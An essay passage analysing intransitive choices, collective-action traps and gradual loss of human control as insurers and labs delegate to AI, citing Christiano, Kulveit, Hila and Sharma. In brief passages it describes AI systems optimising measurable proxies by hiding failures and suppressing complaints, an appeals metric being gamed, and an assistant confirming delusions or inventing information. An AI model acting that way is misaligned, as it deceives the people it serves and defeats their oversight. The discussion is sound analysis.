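Later researchers questioned whether these results show intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who keeps offering an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so the choices fit a transitive ranking that changes from day to day. Over the three days together, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time, which looks like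 a cycle.

Some patterns are too extreme for shifting rankings to explain. If someone picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, they can rank C above A at most 20 per cent of the time, because each time they do so they must also reverse one of those two preferences. Using a test of this kind, Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight participants. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened participants and again found only one.

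The most recent reanalysis is less sceptical. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) combined Tversky's study with four replications, covering 116 people. Models that predict cycles in majority choices fitted best for 29 or 35 per cent of them, depending on the statistical method. For 16 or 23 per cent, the best model predicted choices that could not result from shifting between transitive rankings. These percentages include 26 people whom the original researchers screened out and never tested further. A minority of people therefore seem to choose in circles habitually, at least with gambles designed to provoke it. We can infer little from these experiments about how often a board does so.

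Ranyard and colleagues also found that most of the people with cycles probably gave small differences some weight. These people's choices fitted a model in which people weigh every advantage against every disadvantage, but don't count each one in proportion to its size. Tversky had proved that when options differ in three or more respects, weighing advantages against disadvantages guarantees transitive choices only if each difference counts in proportion to its size.

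Disproportionate weights can also produce a cycle when only two respects are compared. Suppose the directors give a cut in human review a weight equal to the square of its size in percentage points, and give each £500 saved a weight of 2. A one-point cut that saves £500 weighs 1 against 2, so they approve it. Ten such cuts, judged as a single change, weigh 100 against 20, so they would reject it. The directors noticed the loss at every step and still went wrong, because they gave ten small losses much less weight than one loss of the same total size.

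### Comparing with the starting point

Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend judging every option against one distant baseline. The self-torturer, at setting 0, asks how much money would be as good as a move to each other setting. Setting 11 might be worth $60,000, while the self-torturer might pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, despite the $7.49 million that comes with it. The self-torturer considers the settings in a scrambled order, so no two in a row are similar enough to trigger the short cut. The method fails for settings close to the baseline, so the self-torturer has to judge those from a setting further away.

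The directors can do the same from position 4. Reviewing only 5 per cent of refusals saves £47,500 a week and lets through 38 wrongful refusals. If the directors would pay £2,000 to prevent each one, the harm comes to £76,000, so the whole change leaves the company £28,500 a week worse off, and each cut made it £300 worse off. If they would pay only £1,000, the harm is £38,000, so the whole change and every cut in it were improvements. The cycle disappears in both cases, but only the first valuation supports their feeling that the end is worse.

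A believer in genuine intransitivity could rightly object that the method can't show that betterness is transitive, because it gives each option a single number and so produces a transitive ranking whatever the person's judgments are like. Voorhoeve and Binmore propose checking the ranking by using another baseline and by directly comparing options that are far apart. If the answers agree, the judgments about neighbouring options look like the mistake. Tversky's second experiment, about choosing college applicants, gives some support to this view. One participant saw the record of their own cycle and said "I must have made a mistake somewhere". When Tversky explained the short cut, however, the same person called it a reasonable way to choose.

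### Counting the measures that improve

The directors may notice every difference and still go in a circle if they only count which measures improve. Suppose a scorecard rates the company out of ten for speed, affordability and accuracy, and that it leaves out nothing that matters. The company makes three changes:

| Position | Speed | Affordability | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
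| After change 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| After change 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| After change 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Each change improves two of the three measures. A board that approves any change that improves most measures will approve all three and end up with a company that is slower, more expensive and less accurate than before.

The directors can correct this by weighing how much each measure rises or falls. Every change adds one point to each of two measures and takes four points from the third, so if all points matter equally, each change leaves the company two points worse off. With unequal weights, some of the changes may be worth making. For example, if speed matters five times as much as each of the other measures, changes 1 and 2 are improvements and change 3 does much more harm than good. But no fixed set of weights can make all three changes improvements, because together they leave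 the company lower on every measure.

### The same numbers as votes

Suppose instead that the three columns show how well each position serves policyholders, staff and shareholders, and that a representative of each group votes on every change. Change 1 passes with the votes of policyholders and staff, change 2 with those of policyholders and shareholders, and change 3 with those of staff and shareholders. Each group gains one point from each of the two changes it supports and loses four from the one it opposes, so all three fall from 6 to 4.

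Each voter is right about their own interests, but it is a mistake to infer from "most of us gain" that the change is better all things considered. All three groups take part in every decision and could have refused the whole package together, unlike in a case where each group acts on its own.

Weighing amounts is harder between people than between measures. A loss of four points for shareholders outweighs two gains of one point only if a point means roughly the same for each group. As Muñoz notes, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The voters can avoid this problem by putting the starting position back on the ballot. It beats the final position by three votes to none, so nobody has to compare one group's gains with another's losses. If the shareholders had finished at 7, the vote would be two to one, and the board would have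 to compare amounts.

### Whether value itself could work by majority

So far we have treated counting wins as a bad way to find out which position is better. The snack example from Muñoz raised another possibility, that winning the count is what makes a position better. The value of an outcome might be a list of numbers, like a restaurant review that gives four stars for price and five for taste but no overall rating. One outcome would then be better than another, all things considered, if it scored higher on most items in the list.

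On this view, the cycle in the table would be genuine. A single evaluator applies one complete standard, the descriptions of the outcomes stay fixed, and every measure counts equally in every comparison. Each change really would be an improvement, and the start would still be better than the end. Weighing amounts would then replace the true standard with a different one rather than correct an error.

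Muñoz rejects the majority rule because it ignores how large the differences are. Even multiplying one of them by a million would not change the result. He finds threshold rules, like the 50-point one in the last section, simplistic but far more plausible, and they produce cycles too.

The majority rule is also hard to apply to a company because its verdict depends on how many measures there are. If the directors split accuracy into accuracy in paying claims and accuracy in refusing them, and both fall, change 1 wins on two measures and loses on two. The rule then no longer counts it as an improvement, although nothing about the company has changed. Muñoz proposes that there should be exactly one dimension for each genuine and distinct way in which something can be good. The directors would have to decide what those ways are before they could say that any change had won, and they are unlikely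 to find the answer in a scorecard drawn up for management purposes. Until someone defends both the rule and the list of dimensions, the directors are much more likely to have overlooked the size of a loss than to have found a cycle in value.

### Taking "not worse" for "better"

The directors' approval may show only that a step is not worse, as with the second AI system at step 7. When some options are on a par, "not worse than" is not transitive, so the end can be worse than the start even if no step is worse than the one before it.

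The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives an example of options it calls "incommensurable". Kay is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course, and neither is better for her. A seven-day holiday isn't better than the course either. So the six-day holiday is not worse than the course, and the course is not worse than the seven-day holiday, but the six-day holiday is plainly worse than the seven-day one.

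Philosophers disagree about whether options are ever on a par in this way, or whether one is always slightly better and we can't tell which. But people often treat options as if they were on a par, and that is enough to cause the trouble.

Suppose we score the insurer for human control and efficiency, and it starts at (5, 5). It lets the AI hear appeals and moves to (3, 8). Later it brings managers back for certain appeals, but few experienced managers remain and the work goes slowly, so the insurer ends at (4, 4). The first move gives up two points of control for three of efficiency, and the second gives up four points of efficiency for one of control. The directors may reasonably judge that neither move makes things worse. But the insurer now has less human control and less efficiency than at the start.

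The philosopher John Broome describes a similar sequence in the story of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are values that nobody can weigh against each other, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back at its foot. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so turning back is worse than never having set out.

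This case does not conflict with the transitivity of "better than". One position is better than the other only in the pair (5, 5) and (4, 4), and one pair cannot make a cycle. An apparent cycle arises only if the minutes of the two board meetings record each "not worse" as "better".

In the insurer's example the second move took back some control. A series that only ever hands control over can end badly too, if small differences leave two positions on a par but large ones do not. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) describes a rule of this kind. One option is better than another if it is better in some way and worse in none, or if its total score is higher by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 and the company moves through these positions:

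(10, 2) → (8, 3) → (6, 4) → (4, 5) → (2, 6)

Each step reduces control by two points and raises efficiency by one, so the total falls by only 1 and the positions before and after it are on a par. After four steps, the total has fallen from 12 to 8. This drop of 4 exceeds the margin, so the last position is worse than the first. "Better than" is still transitive under this rule.

For every step, the directors should record whether the new position is better than the old one or merely not worse. They can test this by imagining the new position with a small extra advantage, such as appeals that finish a day sooner. If they still can't say that it is better than the old one, the two were probably on a par. If every step is better, transitivity guarantees that the end is better than the start, but a single step that is merely not worse removes that guarantee.

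The board could refuse every step that is not strictly better, but it would then turn down many harmless changes. It could instead allow such steps as long as the new position is not worse than any position the company has already left. In the last example, the company could then take the first three steps but not the fourth.

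## Many delegators: each step better for the one who takes it

So far a single company has taken all the steps. When many companies decide separately, they can all end up worse off even if none of them misjudges anything. This can happen when each step is better for the company that takes it but most of the harm falls on the others.

### One hundred insurers

Suppose 100 insurers compete in one market, and each can hand its claims and appeals over to AI. An insurer that does so saves 3 units of money. But whenever an insurer stops using people to handle appeals, some customers lose faith in insurance generally and buy less from every insurer. This costs each of the 100 insurers 0.05 units, including the one that made the change.

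The insurer that moves is therefore 2.95 better off. The other 99 lose 4.95 between them, so the group loses 2. The sums are the same for the first insurer to move and for the last.

| Insurers that have delegated | Position of each that has | Position of each that has not | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.95 | −0.05 | −2 |
| 30 | 1.50 | −1.50 | −60 |
| 60 | 0 | −3 | −120 |
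| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 | −198 |
| 100 | −2 | – | −200 |

The first insurer to delegate stays better off than it was at the start until 60 have delegated. When all 100 have delegated, each is at −2. The last insurer to delegate has little reason to regret it, because delegating takes it from −4.95 to −2.

A betterness cycle requires one evaluator to make all the comparisons, and this chain of markets fails that requirement. Call the market M0 before anyone delegates, M1 after one insurer has, and so on. The chain appears to form a cycle because each market is better than the one before it, yet M0 is better than M100. But "better" means better for insurer 1 in the first comparison and better for insurer 2 in the next. Insurer 1 puts M0 at 0, M1 at 2.95, M2 at 2.90, and so on down to M100 at −2, so for insurer 1 the first step was an improvement and each of the other 99 made things worse. Every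 insurer ranks the markets by a single series of numbers, so every insurer's ranking is transitive.

The insurers have a *collective-action problem*, in which each does better by acting one way whatever the others do, but all do worse when all act that way. Unlike the three groups in the last section, who outvoted one another, the insurers never vote, so no meeting considers the whole sequence. A merger would solve the problem, because a single company would bear the full cost of 5 for each saving of 3 and so would keep its people. If a united group still went wrong, as Andreou thinks it could, we would need another explanation.

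The table includes only the insurers' interests. If each handover were worth more than 2 to claimants, who get their money sooner, it would be an improvement when everyone's interests are counted. The insurers would still wish they had all held back, but an agreement to do so would be a cartel that harmed their own customers.

### What pushes them to move

An insurer in this example gains the same 2.95 whatever the others do. Real competition can be harsher, because an insurer that delegates can cut its prices and take customers from those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they cannot compete at all.

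They describe other pressures too. People take years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, so investors favour companies that can grow by copying. Laws on minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions make it more expensive to employ people, and few comparable laws apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers stop training staff for it and fewer people choose to learn it. An insurer that wanted to keep human adjusters would then struggle to find any, and the loss of skill also makes the steps harder to reverse.

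Kulveit and colleagues add that the companies that resist will eventually give way to those that don't. Even if ninety out of a hundred insurers refused to delegate on principle, the other ten could undercut them and take over their business. How fast this would happen depends on how much cheaper the ten are and how many customers would pay extra to reach a person. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and measure neither quantity.

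### Delegating and checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies similar reasoning to individual users of AI deciding how carefully to check its work. It describes five ways of using AI. At one extreme, people accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves. At the other, called *instrumental delegation*, they accept whatever the system produces unless an error is obvious. People who mainly want to get a lot done tend to settle there, because fluent answers look trustworthy and checking takes effort.

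Hila then considers two users who can each either check the AI's work when it matters or delegate to produce as much as possible. The letters are the payoffs to the first user:

| | The other user checks | The other user delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First user checks | R | S |
| First user delegates | T | P |

Hila assumes that T > R > P > S, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each user does better by delegating, whatever the other does, since T > R and P > S, but both prefer R to P. The 100 insurers fit the same pattern. Each insurer gets 2.95 if it alone delegates (T), 0 if none delegate (R), −2 if all delegate (P), and −4.95 if it alone holds out (S).

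Hila's model assumes the order of the payoffs. The assumption is plausible when carelessness mainly harms other people, for instance by adding small errors to a body of knowledge that everyone uses. It is less plausible for a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases, since the lawyer is likely to suffer the consequences personally. R could then be higher than T, and there would be no dilemma.

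To explain why people don't simply stop when the results get worse, Hila adapts the economist Brian Arthur's theory of *lock-in*, in which an inferior technology survives because so many people already use it. With Q for the quality of the results, the value of delegating to each user is:

U(n) = Q(n)/C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, C is the effort delegating takes, and r is what each user gains from each other person who delegates. Hila expects quality to fall once n passes a critical number, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work. Suppose C is 2 and r is 0.1. With 10 users and a quality of 10, delegating is worth 5 + 1 = 6. With 60 users and a quality of 4, it is worth 2 + 6 = 8. Delegating has become more attractive even though the results are less than half as good. Careful users start delegating too, because working slowly puts them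 at a disadvantage once most people work fast.

Hila also describes a game in which members of a small team decide whether to disclose how they use AI. Each does best by doing the same as the others, and all do best if everyone discloses. Talking is enough here because nobody gains by breaking an agreement to disclose, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma everyone gains by breaking an agreement to cooperate. Hila thinks real situations mix the two games, so open discussion should help some groups much more than others.

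Norms could spread delegation or limit it. People who only see what others produce may conclude that everyone is delegating and do the same. Hila argues that if people openly discuss how to use AI, they take on obligations to one another, and a lasting minority of careful users may prevent complete lock-in. Institutions can go further and change the payoffs by requiring disclosure, auditing work and penalising carelessness.

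*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small fraction of agents who always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation stable. It also cites experiments on repeated dilemmas in which steadfast cooperators sustained cooperation among more self-interested people. But a minority can only have this effect if the others respond to it. If ten insurers always refused to delegate, each of the other 90 could still gain 2.95 by delegating.

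### Laying off one's own customers

Hila assumes a dilemma, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives one from an economic model. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces sales across its industry.

The model has N identical firms. A firm that automates a job saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker recovers part of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent an amount ℓ of the rest on the industry's products. Since the firms share the market equally, the automating firm keeps all of s but loses only ℓ/N in sales. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

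Each firm then makes the most profit by automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, whatever its rivals do. The firms' combined profits would be highest if each automated a share (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist, which bears all of the lost sales itself, and grows with the number of competitors.

One illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas has seven firms, AI that costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers who spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers who recover 30 per cent of their pay. If we set the wage and k to 1, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The first column below shows the results of their formulas for these values, and the second shows the results when AI is more expensive.

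| | AI costs 30% of a wage | AI costs 50% of a wage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs each firm automates | 65% | 45% |
| Share that would be best for the firms together | 35% | 15% |
| Change in profit per job at the share they choose | +1.6% of a wage | −3.4% of a wage |
| Change in profit per job at the share best for them together | +6.1% of a wage | +1.1% of a wage |

The firms automate 30 percentage points too much in both cases. With the cheaper AI, they still end up slightly more profitable than they were before any automation. With the more expensive AI, owners as well as workers end up worse off than they started, as the insurers did. The model guarantees that firms will automate too much, but not that they will end up worse off than they started.

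Improvements in AI do not close the gap. If AI also produces more per job than a person, each firm automates further to win customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms do the same. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, but each firm still bears only part of the loss in sales it causes.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go on to compare six policies:

| Policy | Does it close the gap? | Reason |
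|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Partly | Laid-off workers earn and spend more |
| Universal basic income | No | It adds the same amount to sales however much firms automate |
| Tax on profits | No | It takes the same proportion of profit at every level of automation |
| Company shares for workers | Partly | Workers spend only some of the profit they receive in the industry |
| Agreement among some of the firms | No | Members still ignore the losses of outsiders, and each gains by cheating |
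| Tax on each automated job | Yes | It charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose |

In the example, the right tax is 0.30 of a wage for each automated job. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce ℓ and therefore the right tax. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs than before, ℓ would become negative, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because displaced workers have suffered large, lasting income losses in the past.

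The comparison covers only one kind of harm. A basic income may be worth having for other reasons, and a tax on automated jobs may be hard to administer. The model also leaves out human control. An insurer that let AI decide every claim but kept all its adjusters on full pay would cause no loss of sales and owe no automation tax, even though people no longer made the decisions. A tax meant to protect human influence would have to apply when firms hand decisions to AI, rather than when they cut jobs.

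### Whether one delegator makes a difference

A director of one of the 100 insurers might object that a loss of 0.05 is too small for anyone to notice, and that if the other companies are going to delegate anyway, holding back would achieve nothing.

Brian Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* examines this objection for people who aim for the best outcome for everyone. The usual answer relies on thresholds. One customer who stops buying chicken may not change a shop's order, but at some point lower sales must reduce it. If the shop orders in batches of 25, each purchase has roughly a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the shop ordered one more for every one it sold.

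The insurers' losses could come in lumps in the same way. Suppose customers react only when newspapers cover the subject, which happens each time another 20 insurers have delegated. Each of the 100 insurers then loses 1. An insurer that does not know its place in the sequence has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a total loss of 100. The expected total loss is still 5, against a saving of 3.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson replies that we often know enough to tell that we are nowhere near a threshold. In his example, a man prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more only if sales pass 18,000, so one extra purchase almost certainly changes nothing. Hedden accepts that this is possible but doubts that shoppers know anything comparable about the world's chicken supply. Spare stock moves the thresholds further apart, so an order is less likely to change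 but changes by more when it does. Hedden's answer is weaker for insurers, who study their market closely and may know how close it is to a threshold.

As with the self-torturer's dial, at least one step toward a harm must make a difference, even if the harm seems to have no threshold because nobody can tell one stage from the next. Hedden infers this from the transitivity of "exactly as good as", not from reports of how each stage feels, so it applies to fairness or public trust as well as to pain.

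There could still be a series in which no step makes things worse, if every market is on a par with the next. Each handover might help some claimants and harm others in ways that nobody can weigh precisely. Hedden's solution depends on not knowing what others will do. If an insurer considers every number of other delegators from 0 to 99 equally likely, holding back gives it an equal chance of each market from M0 to M99, and delegating gives it an equal chance of each from M1 to M100. The only difference is that delegating replaces a 1 in 100 chance of M0 with the same chance of M100. M0 is better, so the insurer should hold back.

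Not everyone accepts the decision rule behind this argument. Under a rival rule, an insurer may delegate whenever it is certain that doing so will not produce a worse market than holding back. Hedden's argument also weakens as the insurer learns what others are doing, and it can learn much of this from companies that announce each new AI system to their investors.

Even if Hedden's argument fully succeeds, it doesn't give the insurers a reason to hold back, because it applies to people who care about everyone. An insurer that cares only about its own profits can agree that its step leaves the group worse off by 2 and take it anyway.

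### Whether loyal AI representatives would help

AI might also help people escape these problems. If every person and company had a capable AI that faithfully served their interests, the AIs could negotiate with one another far faster than 100 boards of directors could. People who are hopeful about this think gradual disempowerment will be largely solved once AI reliably does what its user wants.

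Kulveit and colleagues disagree, arguing that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. In the insurer example, even a perfectly loyal adviser would tell its insurer to delegate, because delegating is worth 2.95 to that insurer whatever the other 99 do.

Much depends on whether collective-action problems become easier or harder when everyone grows more capable together. In an arms race between several small states, each with its own AI diplomat, the diplomats might devise a treaty that human negotiators had missed, and a way to verify compliance. But they might also rush to commit to threats before the others did, to force them to back down. A state with a less capable diplomat could refuse a complicated treaty for fear of a trap it couldn't see.

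Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with the employer over layoffs would not solve the problem they study, even if bargaining cost nothing. Most of the sales lost because of layoffs are lost by rival firms, which take no part in those negotiations. Bargaining between the firms would involve the right parties, but each firm would still gain by breaking the agreement. Han and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people cooperate more or less when they delegate to AI agents. Representatives' loyalty to their clients would not be enough to solve the problem, but representatives clearly could solve it if they could make promises that their clients were unable to break.

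### Changing the payoffs or binding the parties

Each insurer will keep delegating until it no longer benefits from doing so or something prevents it. Arguing that betterness is transitive would not stop the insurers, since none of them doubts it.

A tax can make delegating unprofitable. If each insurer had to pay 4.95 to delegate, which is what its move costs the other 99, it would gain 2.95, pay 4.95 and end up 2 worse off. Its own loss would then equal the group's, so it would not delegate. An insurer that could save 6 instead of 3 would still delegate and pay the tax, which is the right result because the group would gain 1. A ban would prevent that gain. But the government has to know roughly how large the harm is before it can set a tax. It might be able to estimate lost sales, but nobody has a price for the public's loss of influence over its institutions.

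If all 100 insurers instead agreed to hold back, each would stand at 0 rather than −2. If only 61 held back and the other 39 delegated, the 61 would stand at −1.95, barely better than if everyone had delegated, while the 39 would stand at +1.05. If one more insurer left the agreement, the remaining 60 would do no better than if everyone delegated.

Every member of the full agreement would also gain 2.95 by cheating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons to expect such agreements to fail. Companies cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated. There are too many companies to negotiate with one another, and each harms the others too little to be worth pursuing. Automation is expensive to reverse, so threatening to retaliate later does not undo it.

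Common rules with an inspector avoid some of these difficulties, because a public authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that competitors would never show each other. The fine must be large enough to deter cheating. If inspectors catch half of those who break the rule, an insurer expects to lose by cheating only if the fine is more than 5.90.

### Pacing frontier AI

The companies that build the most advanced AI face a similar choice about their own research. A company that lets its newest model help build the next one may pull ahead of its rivals, but if the process gets out of control, everyone is in danger. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the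 letter, argues that companies and governments must prepare early or they may be unable to coordinate. It also quotes OpenAI's view that the world will need to pace AI development at some point.

In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out what a law might require. Lotz (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* as a sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) lists its five principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research.

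All five would bind every company the law covered. Anthropic has also acted alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

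We expect one company's restraint to achieve little while its competitors carry on. Anthropic bears the disadvantages of waiting at least six weeks, but much of any gain in safety goes to everyone else.

A waiting period after every new AI model would delay superintelligence, but by less than Amodei hopes for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an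 hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop.

It also matters which companies the rules would bind. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Amodei's proposals as relying mainly on a slowdown within the United States, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the plan to need an international agreement. A purely American law would resemble the agreement among 61 insurers, because the companies it bound would lose by holding back while outsiders got most of the benefit. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious,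 and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. A national rule need not wait for preparation, since the AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require American companies to slow down.

A leading company that asks for regulation may be accused of *regulatory capture*, meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. Amodei's support for binding rules does not settle whether the accusation is true, because a company might ask for them either to keep out competitors or to slow down without falling behind. We can learn more from which companies each rule would burden most. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are a heavier burden for a small developer than for Anthropic, so they could protect large companies if the law applied to everyone. The waiting period would mainly hold back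 whichever company had just trained the most advanced model, so it would be a poor way for a leader to protect its position.

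## Steps that are better only on what is measured

A company with no competitors can still make itself worse off through careful decisions if it judges each step only by what it measures. The insurer's monthly reports might cover cost per claim, days until payment and the size of the backlog. Half of the directors' reasons for approving the ten steps were about speed. An *efficiency proxy* is a measured quantity, such as cost or time per case, that people use in place of the full value of an outcome.

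To see what goes wrong, we can split the value of each position into two parts:

full value = measured part + unmeasured part

The measured part is everything in the monthly reports, and the unmeasured part is whatever else matters, such as a claimant's chance of reaching someone who can correct a mistake, or people's say over what counts as a good decision. Both start at 0. Suppose there are ten steps, and step k adds 4 points to the measured part and subtracts k points from the unmeasured part. After n steps the measured part is 4n and the unmeasured part is −n(n + 1)/2.

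| Position | Measured part | Unmeasured part | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | −10 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | −15 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | −21 | 3 |
| 7 | 28 | −28 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | −36 | −4 |
| 9 | 36 | −45 | −9 |
| 10 | 40 | −55 | −15 |

The results in the monthly reports improve ten times in a row, by 40 points in all. The unmeasured part falls by 55, so the company ends up 15 points below where it started. Full value peaks at 6 after the third and fourth steps and then falls.

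Each column of totals gives a transitive ranking, but the two rankings disagree. On the measured part, position 10 is the best and position 0 is the worst. On full value, positions 3 and 4 tie for best and position 10 is the worst. The directors see a cycle only because they judged the steps by the measured part but compared the end with the start by full value. They weighed the amounts correctly, unlike a board that counts wins on a scorecard, but their list of what to measure was incomplete.

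The directors should have stopped at position 3 or 4. Refusing all delegation would have avoided the loss of 15 but also given up a gain of 6. Checking whether the company was still better off than before it used AI would not have told them when to stop, because at positions 5 and 6 it was still better off than before but already below its peak.

The figures are invented, and the right stopping point depends on how the unmeasured losses change from step to step. Here they grow because the early steps leave people in place who can make up for them. An adjuster who reads a summary can still open the file, but nobody can make up for the loss of the last human appeal. If every step removed 3 unmeasured points instead, all ten would be improvements and the company would end at +10. If every step removed 5, all ten would do harm and the company would end at −10. The monthly reports would be the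 same in all three cases because they include only the measured gains.

### Reading the figures too early, or aiming at them

An insurer could also go wrong by measuring everything that matters but reading the figures too soon. Suppose it reduces its checks and saves 2 units a year. Wronged claimants take two years to bring their cases to court, and from the third year on, the cases cost the company 3 units a year. A review after two years would show a gain of 4, but after ten years the company has saved 20 and paid out 24. Lost skill can also take years to appear in the figures, as the next section discusses using a study of colonoscopies.

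A measure can also stop working because people aim at it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that this happens to any measure people make their target.

Suppose again that the insurer wrongly refuses 40 claims a week. Half of the claimants appeal, and managers find in favour of all 20. The directors then offer the AI's vendor a bonus for halving successful appeals. The vendor can earn it by making the system more accurate, so that it wrongly refuses only 20 people, of whom 10 appeal. Or it can make the appeal form so long that only 10 of the original 40 people finish it. Successful appeals fall to 10 either way, but the number of people who never get the money they are owed falls from 20 to 10 in the first case and rises to 30 in the second. Before the bonus, successful appeals were a fair guide to accuracy, because nobody had a reason to reduce them in any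 other way.

Delegation can make the number of reversals unreliable as a measure even if nobody is trying to lower it. While managers hear appeals, a low number is evidence that the AI decides well. From position 9 on, the AI hears every appeal against its own decisions. Reversals could then drop to almost nothing because the AI repeats its original mistakes on appeal.

### An early warning

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied this reasoning to a whole society. He contrasted goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals behind them. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whichever scores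 best.

In Christiano's scenario, police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about them, so people rely on trial and error for the corrections too, again using something easy to measure as the goal. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for a time and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals.

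Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want, though he thought people would more likely avoid catastrophe. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman doubted that society would stay in such a halfway state for long. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, including the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook, and that people who could no longer undo it would go on to lose nearly all control. They disagreed about how long the slow decline could last, and neither had data on it. Researchers have since collected data on one of Christiano's examples, the difference between reported satisfaction and actually living well.

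### Approval ratings for an AI assistant

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues compared these ratings with signs that a conversation might be undermining the user's judgement.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone asked to comment on a plan to clear a forest might wrongly believe that the forest is scrubland. They might know it is a forest but let an AI talk them out of caring about it. Or they might care but, being short of time, send an AI-written comment that does not express their view.

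A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these results. They examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of three scales. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

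| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

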